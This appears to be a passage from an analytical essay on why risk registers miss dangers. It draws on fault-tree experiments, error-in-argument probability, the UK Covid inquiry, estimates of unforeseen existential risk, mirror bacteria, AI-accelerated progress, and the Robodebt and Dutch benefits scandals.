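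The agency believes its expected loss is 3, but the true figure is 13. Its register would still look nearly complete to anyone who counted accidents, because A and B cause 88% of them. The agency has a nine in ten chance of going fifty years without C occurring. If it does, every accident in that time will match an entry in the register, and officials could reasonably take this as a sign that they had done their work well.

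The omission also skews the agency's spending. Suppose it can afford either a barrier that halves the chance of hazard B or extra training for emergency crews that cuts the loss from any accident by a fifth. Counting only the hazards in the register, the barrier saves 1 a year and the training saves 0.6, so the agency builds the barrier. But the training would have saved 2.6 once unlisted hazards were included. Planners who work from a list of known hazards will tend to undervalue measures that help in any accident.

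The probability given for a listed risk can be too high or too low, and experience may correct it. But leaving out a source of loss always makes the estimated total too low, and the assessment has no entry for that source to correct.

Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it. A scenario missing from the risk table therefore makes the calculated total wrong and leaves the people exposed to the danger with no reason to take precautions.

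The same three questions now guide much of the work on AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to trace each path from a source of danger to a harm, and to estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. They complain that published scenarios tend to concentrate on one field, such as cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and that most published estimates measure what a model can do rather than the harm that might follow. More scenarios would fill some of these gaps, but nobody could tell from the finished table how many were left.

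### What people put under "all other problems"

Assessors who have left something out might still sense that their list is incomplete and allow for what is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: a flat battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The researchers asked them to imagine 100 cars that would not start and estimate how many belonged to each branch.

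A second group of mechanics saw the same tree with three branches missing. Cars still break down for the missing reasons, so the group should have counted all of those cases under "all other problems". The number they put there rose by only about half as much as it should have. As an invented example, suppose the first group had given 40 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". The second group should then have given "all other problems" 48 cases, but would have given it only 28. They would have assigned the other 20 to causes still on the tree, making those causes look more common than they were. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

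Mechanics deal with the missing causes all the time, and every participant's diagram had a line for other problems. If people discount a familiar fault because it isn't on the diagram, they are unlikely to allow enough for a fault that no one has ever seen. The experiment compared two groups with each other and not with repair records, so it can't show which group was closer to the truth. Perhaps the longer tree made the causes it listed look too common. But the experiment does show that people's estimate for "other problems" depends heavily on which causes whoever wrote the list happened to include.

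Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and the word "ignition" calls up faults that the word "other" does not. They may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, and file it under one that is still there. Or they may trust the diagram and assume that whoever drew it included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied what they told people about where the tree came from, and in separate tasks asked them to think of causes and sort them into branches. Ease of recall was a broad source of error, unclear categories made it worse in some cases, and trust in the diagram explained none of it.

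A warning at the top of a risk register that the list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much, because the problem was not that people trusted the list too much. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that making people think of further causes can backfire, though it sounds more promising than a warning.

 

People asked to list many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked to list only a few. They found the longer task hard and apparently took this to mean that few other causes existed. Further experiments found this reaction among people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had actually recalled, and were less biased overall, but still biased.

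A committee of generalists that struggles to name a tenth danger may become more confident that there are only nine. Specialists should get better results from the same exercise. With a new technology, however, it may be unclear who the specialists are, and nobody can remember a failure that has never happened. Touzet and colleagues include fault trees among the tools they would adapt for AI, but AI assessors have nothing like a mechanic's years of experience with repairs.

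### Mistakes inside the argument

An assessor can list the right hazard and still leave something out when reasoning about it. In 1975, American scientists estimated how far a nuclear war would cool the climate, but they considered dust and not smoke. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much a reader should allow for such mistakes.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of X all things considered:

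P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is slightly higher, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

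One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, so these rates are only a rough guide.

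"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into flaws of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy of the explosion. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody had yet discovered that radioactive decay heats the planet. A careful colleague could have caught the mistake over units, but no one could have found Kelvin's by checking his work, because finding it took a discovery in another part of physics.

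Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to measure.

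The safety case had a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems. Such a disaster would leave nobody to observe it, so any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however common such disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

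The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety report had only one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in safety papers have no bearing on whether the world ends, so a far lower figure is reasonable. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but both sides expected that, so it does not settle the disagreement.

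Some other objections are easier to answer. Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The case for correcting such estimates may itself be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right raises one in a billion to about one in ten million. The correction hardly matters for common dangers, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

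A harder objection is that the formula seems to rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The colliders were different because physicists had described ways they might cause harm. This answer works well for pencils, but it limits the formula's use for unknown unknowns, because a danger nobody has imagined has no described mechanism either and would cancel out in the same way. To include such a danger in the calculation, a planner needs a separate reason to think that one option hides more dangers than the other, for example that it creates conditions that have never existed before.

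Extra arguments can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assessed the black holes that the CERN machine might create. They argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have revealed the danger. If that reasoning also failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But this figure holds only if the arguments are independent, and scientists who share a blind spot may make the same mistake in all three.

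Even so, nobody should read the resulting figures too literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The physics may imply such a figure if it is right, but no one has a record of being right often enough to support that figure as the chance of disaster.

### Why evidence may not reveal what is missing

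Institutions also learn from experience, so they might hope that evidence will eventually fill the gaps in an incomplete list. The standard rule for learning from evidence, Bayes' theorem, multiplies the probability each explanation had before the evidence came in by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a health agency is investigating an outbreak and has thought of two possible causes, bad food (60%) and a virus (40%). A blood test gives a result that turns up in 1% of food poisonings and 2% of infections with the virus. Multiplying each starting probability by these rates gives 0.6% and 0.8%, which are then rescaled to add up to 100%, giving 43% for food and 57% for the virus. The agency now leans towards the virus, although the result fits neither explanation well. The real cause is a leak from a chemical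 store, which would produce this result half the time. If the agency had given a leak even a 5% chance at the start, the test result would have raised it to 65%. But the agency never listed a leak, and Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among the explanations already listed.

On the agency's own assumptions, the test result had only a 1.4% chance of occurring, so an alert statistician might suspect that the list was incomplete. But the result does not identify the missing cause, and results that unlikely occur by chance about once in every 70 tests. An agency that ran thousands of tests could not rethink its whole list every time one occurred.

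The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, for what the agency should believe once somebody mentions the chemical store. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the odds between them stay the same. If the agency had heard about the store before the blood test and given a leak 5%, food would have fallen from 60% to 57% and the virus from 40% to 38%, leaving the odds between them at three to two. The rule is attractive because merely learning that a leak is possible seems to give no reason to change one's mind about how likely food is compared with a virus. It does not determine how much probability the leak itself should get.

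The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the odds between old ones. Suppose the agency favoured food because nearly all the patients had eaten in the same canteen. Then an engineer raises a possibility nobody had considered, that the canteen's ventilation spread an airborne virus. The shared canteen is now much weaker evidence for food, so the three-to-two odds should shift towards the virus. A defender of the rule could reply that noticing a possibility and reconsidering the evidence are separate steps, and that the rule covers only the first. That may be right, but the agency needs to know what to believe after both.

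The objection implies that a newly recognised danger may require revising existing entries in a risk register as well as adding a new one. Analysts had treated fire as local damage, for example, but after the discovery of nuclear winter they had to consider it as a threat to harvests on other continents. Both sides of this debate, however, are discussing what to do after somebody has had the new idea.

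### Britain plans for influenza

Once an institution has a list of risks, it assigns people and money to the risks on it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), examined how this worked in the UK, which many observers had thought was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

British officials grouped risks together instead of trying to list every disease. They described each group with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible example for planners to work from. They had two scenarios for human infectious diseases. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was a newly emerging disease, based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that had caused a limited number of cases. They assumed very different numbers of deaths for the two scenarios.

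| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from an emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The list had no entry for a pandemic caused by a new disease other than influenza. A health department briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year. With 750,000 deaths in such a pandemic, that is 22,500 expected deaths a year. An emerging disease that killed 200 people would account for at most 200 expected deaths a year, even if one arrived annually. Hallett does not make this calculation, but it shows how underestimating a risk can have nearly the same effect as leaving it off the list.

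The choice of scenario led planners to take widespread illness and death from influenza as given, so they concentrated on coping with the results and paid little attention to stopping the spread. When 2020 began, Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand to the scale of a pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. National risk assessments had repeatedly referred to a contingency plan for SARS, but when the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

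Hallett rejected several witnesses' description of the pandemic as a "black swan", an event so far beyond experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do, so a larger outbreak was foreseeable. Specialists knew of the danger, but planners left it off their register. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether anyone can anticipate something wholly new, but it does show that experts' knowledge of a danger may not reach the register, even when the register already has an entry for something similar.

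Katharine Hammond, who headed the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. The system used a few good scenarios to identify the capabilities the country would need, and relied on adapting them quickly when something else happened. Planning for many kinds of pandemic, she said, would have required more staff than she had. Her defence has merit. It is easy to pick out the one scenario that mattered after the event, and most Western experts had agreed that influenza was the greatest threat. But officials can only adapt a capability they already have, and a scenario that assumed the disease would spread gave them little reason to build contact tracing.

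Hallett wanted a range of scenarios for each risk, and less weight on how likely each one is. Scientific witnesses suggested basing the scenarios on every route by which an infection might pass from one person to another. There are far fewer routes than diseases, so a plan for each route would cover many diseases that nobody has yet encountered. By 2022 the government had added more general pandemic scenarios to its assessment. Planning by route works because biology limits how infections travel, but nobody has a comparably short list of the ways future technologies could do harm.

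### Can a catch-all category solve the problem?

In the 1970s, critics of reactor safety studies told Kaplan and Garrick that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that this was a fair criticism of the method, but not that it was a reason to stop building reactors. Whatever a country builds instead will have unlisted dangers too. This is a useful reply to people who notice the gaps only in projects they dislike. But it does not show that the gaps are equally large, and a new kind of technology may well have more unlisted dangers than one with a long record.

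Kaplan and Garrick also proposed a remedy, which was to add a row called "other" to the table. The list is then complete by definition, so the analyst can stop arguing about whether something is missing and ask how probable "other" is. There is some evidence to use for this, because no "other" scenario can have happened yet. If one had, the analyst would have given it its own row. Kaplan and Garrick suggested using Bayes' theorem to work out how much evidence the years without such a scenario provide.

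A clean safety record is good evidence that accidents are not frequent, but it reveals very little about how rare they are. Suppose that a type of plant has run for a total of 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If such accidents happened once in 100 years of operation, a clean record this long would be almost impossible. If they happened once in 10,000 years, there would be a 90% chance of a clean record, and if they happened once in a million years, a 99.9% chance. An analyst who began by thinking the last two rates equally likely would end up at 48% and 52%, barely closer to choosing between them, although one rate is a hundred times the other. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on what the analyst believed at the start, and this is the kind of judgment that people shown a shortened fault tree got wrong. For disasters that would leave no survivors, a clean record is even weaker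 evidence, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom give.

The "other" row also needs a figure for the damage. Suppose the agency with the two named hazards correctly guesses that there is a 0.2% chance of something else. It doesn't know what that might be, so it assumes a loss of 200, the average for the kinds of accident it knows. The row then adds 0.4 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 3.4, when the correct total is 13. Even with the right probability, the agency's estimate is wrong by almost as much as before.

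A catch-all entry could be of some use if its figures were better. An agency that put the expected loss from "other" at 10 would see that general training was worth more than the barrier. It might also keep a larger reserve, similar to the "ample buffer" that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend in assessments of AI. But "other" has no warning signs to watch for, and an estimate of its expected loss would not help a laboratory decide what to test for, a customs officer decide what to look for, or a health ministry decide which equipment to store.

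The Welsh Government tried something close to a catch-all before the pandemic. Its 2014 corporate register named pandemic influenza, but the 2019 version replaced this with a single entry for a "disruption event", meant to cover emergencies of every kind, and contained no specific measures against a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official from 2021, told the inquiry that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance". The entry covered Covid-19 but left Wales no better prepared for it. Kaplan and Garrick wanted "other" added to the most complete list an analyst could draw up, whereas the Welsh register used a general category in place of a named one.

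Northern Ireland's health department came closer to a useful general warning. Its 2018–2019 risk register recorded that inadequate planning might leave the health and care system unable to respond to "any emergency". The warning identified a weakness in the system without predicting a particular emergency. The department told the inquiry that it had lacked the resources to act on it.

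## How large might the risk from unimagined technologies be?

Nobody can measure the risk from technologies that no one has imagined, and very few people have tried to estimate it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen dangers created by humans would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-run prospects) within a hundred years. Five years earlier, two other researchers had estimated the risk from a similar category at 1 in 1,000. Both figures are personal judgements. History gives good reason to think that today's lists of dangers are incomplete, but it does not show which estimate is more accurate.

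### Two estimates

The lower figure comes from Pamlin and Armstrong's *Global Challenges* (2015), a survey of twelve threats to civilisation. They called their category "unknown consequences", while Ord called his "unforeseen anthropogenic risks". Their figures for other dangers help put the two estimates in context.

| Cause of existential catastrophe within a century | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
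|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen risks or unknown consequences | 3.3% (1 in 30) | 0.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 2% (1 in 50) | no such category |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The estimates in the two columns are much more similar in ranking than in size. Ord thinks unforeseen dangers are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong think they are 20 times as likely. But Ord's probability for unforeseen dangers is 33 times theirs.

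The two categories cover slightly different things. Pamlin and Armstrong's examples include a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, computer games so addictive that players would rather die than stop, and a radio signal that attracts hostile aliens. Someone has already imagined these dangers, so they are known unknowns. Most people leave them off their lists because they sound silly. Pamlin and Armstrong reply that many of today's risks would have sounded silly to people in the past, and that a large number of very unlikely dangers can add up. Ord puts aliens under "other anthropogenic risks". According to Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that category also covers nanotechnology, lasting dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Adding Ord's two categories together would make his estimate about 50 times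 as high as Pamlin and Armstrong's.

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* how he had arrived at his estimate of 1 in 30. He said it was "very unclear". He thought the figure should not be much lower, because people had recognised so many of today's main risks only recently. He found it harder to explain why it should not be higher. Koehler suggested that a hundred years is a short time, and that over a million years an unknown danger would probably be the most likely cause of catastrophe. Ord thought that could be right, and said he expected humanity to get better at protecting itself.

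Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is far outside it. Aird found even this range surprisingly narrow, and thought that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain after years of research. A weather forecaster who often gives a 1 in 30 chance of rain can check those forecasts by counting how many of the days were wet, but nobody can check Ord's estimate this way because it is a single forecast about one century.

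Newer work has added arguments but few numbers. *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024) reassessed four named risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed overview of the field, concluded that technologies not yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction, but gave no figure for that risk. It also reported a 2008 survey in which experts gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, mostly from emerging or future technology. That total includes dangers the experts could name, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from unknown ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork.

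*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide governments. This objection applies even more strongly to estimates of the risk from technologies that nobody has imagined, because people can at least study AI. A government could still reasonably conclude from the arguments that this risk is too large to ignore, but it should not base a budget on the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 60.

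### The argument from history

The main argument for a substantial figure is Ord's thought experiment about the scientists of 1930. Their list of threats would have lacked nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. It would also have lacked AI and probably climate change. The idea that human activity could warm the planet dates from 1896, but it began to gain support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a danger in the 1980s. Since the scientists of 1930 would have missed most of the dangers in the table, today's experts may be overlooking something comparable.

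Researchers today are in a somewhat different position from their predecessors, because they know that inventions can threaten civilisation and some of them look for such threats full time. Ord answers that people who tried to predict such threats in the past did not do well. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no particular sign that humanity was running out of new risks to discover.

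A more serious limitation is that none of the dangers missing from the imaginary list has caused an existential catastrophe in the 96 years since 1930. The thought experiment shows that experts overlook dangers, but not how often an overlooked danger causes such a catastrophe. No society could learn this from its own history, because any society able to look back has survived.

Ord's estimates also suggest that more recently recognised dangers tend to be larger. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in a million per century and from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000. He gives 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and climate change, which people came to see as dangers in the twentieth century. His estimates are highest for engineered pandemics and AI, which depend mostly on technology still to come. If this trend holds, the next dangers to be recognised may be larger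 still.

This extrapolation is weak evidence because the trend comes from one person's judgements. The trend also cannot continue at the same rate for long, since a probability of 1 in 10 cannot increase tenfold twice. IEET's *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* offers a reason to expect some such trend, which is that more powerful technologies should have more devastating unintended effects. That is plausible, but more powerful technology can also help people detect and repair damage, and the argument does not establish which effect grows faster.

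### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do a mixture of good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to care. Nuclear weapons, for example, require materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody could have known this before physicists did the research. If anyone could have made a bomb from common household materials, civilisation might not have lasted long after the discovery.

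How much reassurance a long run of harmless inventions gives depends on what a person believed at the start. Suppose people have drawn 100 major inventions, none of them black, and will draw another 100 in the coming century. One observer starts by treating every share of black balls from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* safe draws, this observer should put the chance that the next *m* are also safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Here that is 101/201, so the chance that at least one of the next 100 balls is black is about 50%. A second observer, who starts by believing that at most one ball in a million is black, puts that chance at no more than about 0.01%. Ord's 3.3% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% both lie between these two answers, so the record is compatible with either estimate.

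The formula also treats every draw from the urn as alike, but inventors choose what to look for, and the technologies not yet invented may differ from those we already have. A technology can also turn out to be more dangerous than it first appeared, as nuclear weapons did when scientists discovered nuclear winter.

### What humanity's survival can rule out

Humanity's past is much more informative about natural dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be an unremarkable 37%. Ord therefore concludes that the natural risk is probably below about 1 in 2,000 per century. This limit includes undiscovered natural dangers, because they would have killed people whether or not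 anyone knew about them.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a stricter limit, based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*, which puts the risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. He also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that bands of hunter-gatherers were not, so an old danger could cause new kinds of damage. The true limit may also be somewhat looser than these figures because only a species that has survived can look back at its own record, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about particle colliders.

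The same reasoning fails for new technologies because their records are so short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in each century, humanity would have had a 57% chance of surviving this long. A technology that nobody has invented has no record. Evidence from an early version may not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

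Pamlin and Armstrong mention a way to estimate the total risk from known and unknown causes, based on the apparent absence of other civilisations. Astronomers have found no sign of any, although many planets like Earth are older than Earth and a spacefaring species could apparently spread even between galaxies. One possible explanation is that intelligent species usually destroy themselves before they spread. If so, the total risk is high, and subtracting the known risks would leave an estimate for the unknown ones. But we would also see no other civilisations if life hardly ever began, and in that case their absence would not be evidence about humanity's future. Pamlin and Armstrong call such methods very speculative.

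### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently added mirror bacteria to the list of possible dangers. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made from the opposite set. Immune systems and the organisms that eat bacteria depend on molecules that fit together by shape, so they might fail to recognise or digest a mirror bacterium.

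In December 2024 a group of leading scientists published a warning in *Science* and called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they thought these bacteria would likely resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The bacteria might then spread through the environment and cause widespread lethal infections.

Ord's table, published less than five years earlier, has no separate entry for this danger. That supports the argument from history, since one of the most careful lists available did not separately identify a threat that leading biologists now take very seriously. The case is more encouraging than nuclear winter because the scientists raised the alarm before anyone had made the organism. But their warning is a prediction about something that does not exist, and a single case doesn't show how many similar dangers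 remain.

### Reasons to think the risk is smaller

Broad categories of known risk can reduce the figure for unforeseen risks only if the estimates for those categories already allow for surprises within them. Robert Wiblin suggested to Ord in an interview that there may not be much left for an "unforeseen" category, because AI covers the dangers of computing, pandemics cover those of the life sciences, and nuclear weapons cover those of physics. Mirror bacteria belong to the life sciences, which seems to support him, but an analyst who estimated the risk of engineered pandemics by thinking about modified viruses would not have allowed for an organism that could also infect crops and wild animals. If the analyst then lowered the figure for unforeseen risks because pandemics were already covered, that danger would not be counted in either estimate.

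New risks may look large mainly because people understand them poorly, and Ord accepts part of this explanation. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who knew only how violent asteroid impacts are might think them a very likely cause of extinction, but that humanity's long survival shows otherwise. There is no such record to lower the estimates for AI or engineered pandemics. Ord agreed that large estimates for uncertain risks could change the most as evidence comes in.

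Ranking the risks makes this problem worse. Suppose ten hazards each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. An analyst estimates each one independently and is equally likely to get it right, put it ten times too high or put it ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one hazard will appear as 1 in 100 and go to the top of the list. The largest errors are likely to be about the least understood hazards, so those hazards will tend to fill the top places. Extrapolating from them to unknown hazards would carry the error over.

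Better knowledge can reduce a risk. When Ord wrote his book, the UN's climate panel thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. It has since narrowed the range to between 2.5 °C and 4 °C. Ord counts this as a reduction in existential risk because the most extreme warming now looks less likely, although the climate itself works as it always did. Research on nuclear winter had the opposite effect, revealing a danger that earlier estimates had missed. Most frightening possibilities will probably turn out to be less dangerous than they first seemed, but this does not prove that the original estimates were too high. If thirty separate dangers each deserve a probability of 1 in 30, about 29 of them will not happen.

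Ord did not go higher than 1 in 30 because he thought humanity had a decent chance of managing such risks well within the century, which would reduce the risk from every cause. The evidence since 2020 is mixed. Scientists produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. Yet Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field. If the estimate is low because it assumes people will take precautions, a government cannot use it as a reason not to take them.

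### If a century of progress took ten years

All these estimates cover a hundred years, but new technologies may not keep arriving at the usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total research effort AI systems can supply would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI matched the human contribution, the combined effort would grow far faster than it ever has. They imagine the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

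As an illustration, if Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks is spread evenly over a hundred years, the annual risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 29/30, so *r* is about 0.034%. If the same progress took ten years and brought the same total risk, then (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 29/30, and the annual risk would be about ten times higher, at 0.34%. If progress then continued at that speed for the rest of the hundred years, with the same annual risk, the total risk would reach about 29%.

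The calculation needs several assumptions besides Ord's estimate:

- **The risk comes from new inventions.** Some unforeseen dangers may already be possible, as nuclear winter was in the 1960s, and faster invention would not make those more likely.
- **Dangerous fields speed up as much as the rest.** MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computing to accelerate more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.
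- **Each invention remains as dangerous as before.** Institutions would have less time to respond to each one, which could raise the risk, while AI might help them respond faster. If haste doubled the total risk for the same amount of progress, the annual figure would be about 0.69%. If better tools halved it, the figure would be about 0.17%.
- **Ord's figure describes a century at the ordinary pace.** He thought there was about a 50% chance that someone would build AI more intelligent than humanity within the century, so he may already have allowed for some acceleration. Multiplying his annual figure by ten would then count part of the effect twice.

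The same calculation applied to Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% gives an annual risk of 0.001% at the ordinary pace and 0.01% during the accelerated decade. The higher figure is still less than a third of the annual risk that Ord's figure implies at the ordinary pace.

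## What unanticipated risks arise when institutions rely on AI?

An institution that relies on AI may make the same mistake in many places at once, lose the skill to check the AI's advice, and learn about its failures late. Researchers have described these dangers in general terms, but an office that has just installed the software may not anticipate them. AI models have also behaved in ways their developers did not expect, so they may fail in ways that no one has described yet.

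A harm can surprise people because nobody foresaw it, or because the people in charge ignored someone who did. Officials caught up in a scandal have an obvious motive to say that no one could have known, so that claim is worth checking in each case. By the standard applied to nuclear winter, a vague feeling that computers go wrong does not count as foresight, because nobody could check it or act on it.

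### Two scandals from simpler software

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the system used tax records and spread the income evenly over time. Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$750 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits and gets a bill for money they don't owe.

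The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reported that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that total redress, including cancelled debts, was about A$2.4 billion. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion.

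Many people saw the problem while the scheme was running. A royal commission, a public inquiry, heard that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. According to The Independent, the commission revealed that officials went ahead even though they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. This statement comes from a later government made up of the ministers' political opponents, but the evidence to the commission is consistent with it. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. It has taken longer to establish who was responsible. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* describes the national anti-corruption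 commission's 445-page report on its reinvestigation, published in March 2026.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites an assessment of the Dutch childcare benefits affair by the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutional law. The Commission found that rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and a lack of effective remedies had led to systematic errors and delayed their correction. A lawyer could have spotted such faults by reading the rules, but the paper does not record whether anyone did, so we cannot tell from the paper alone whether the harm was unforeseen or warnings went unheard.

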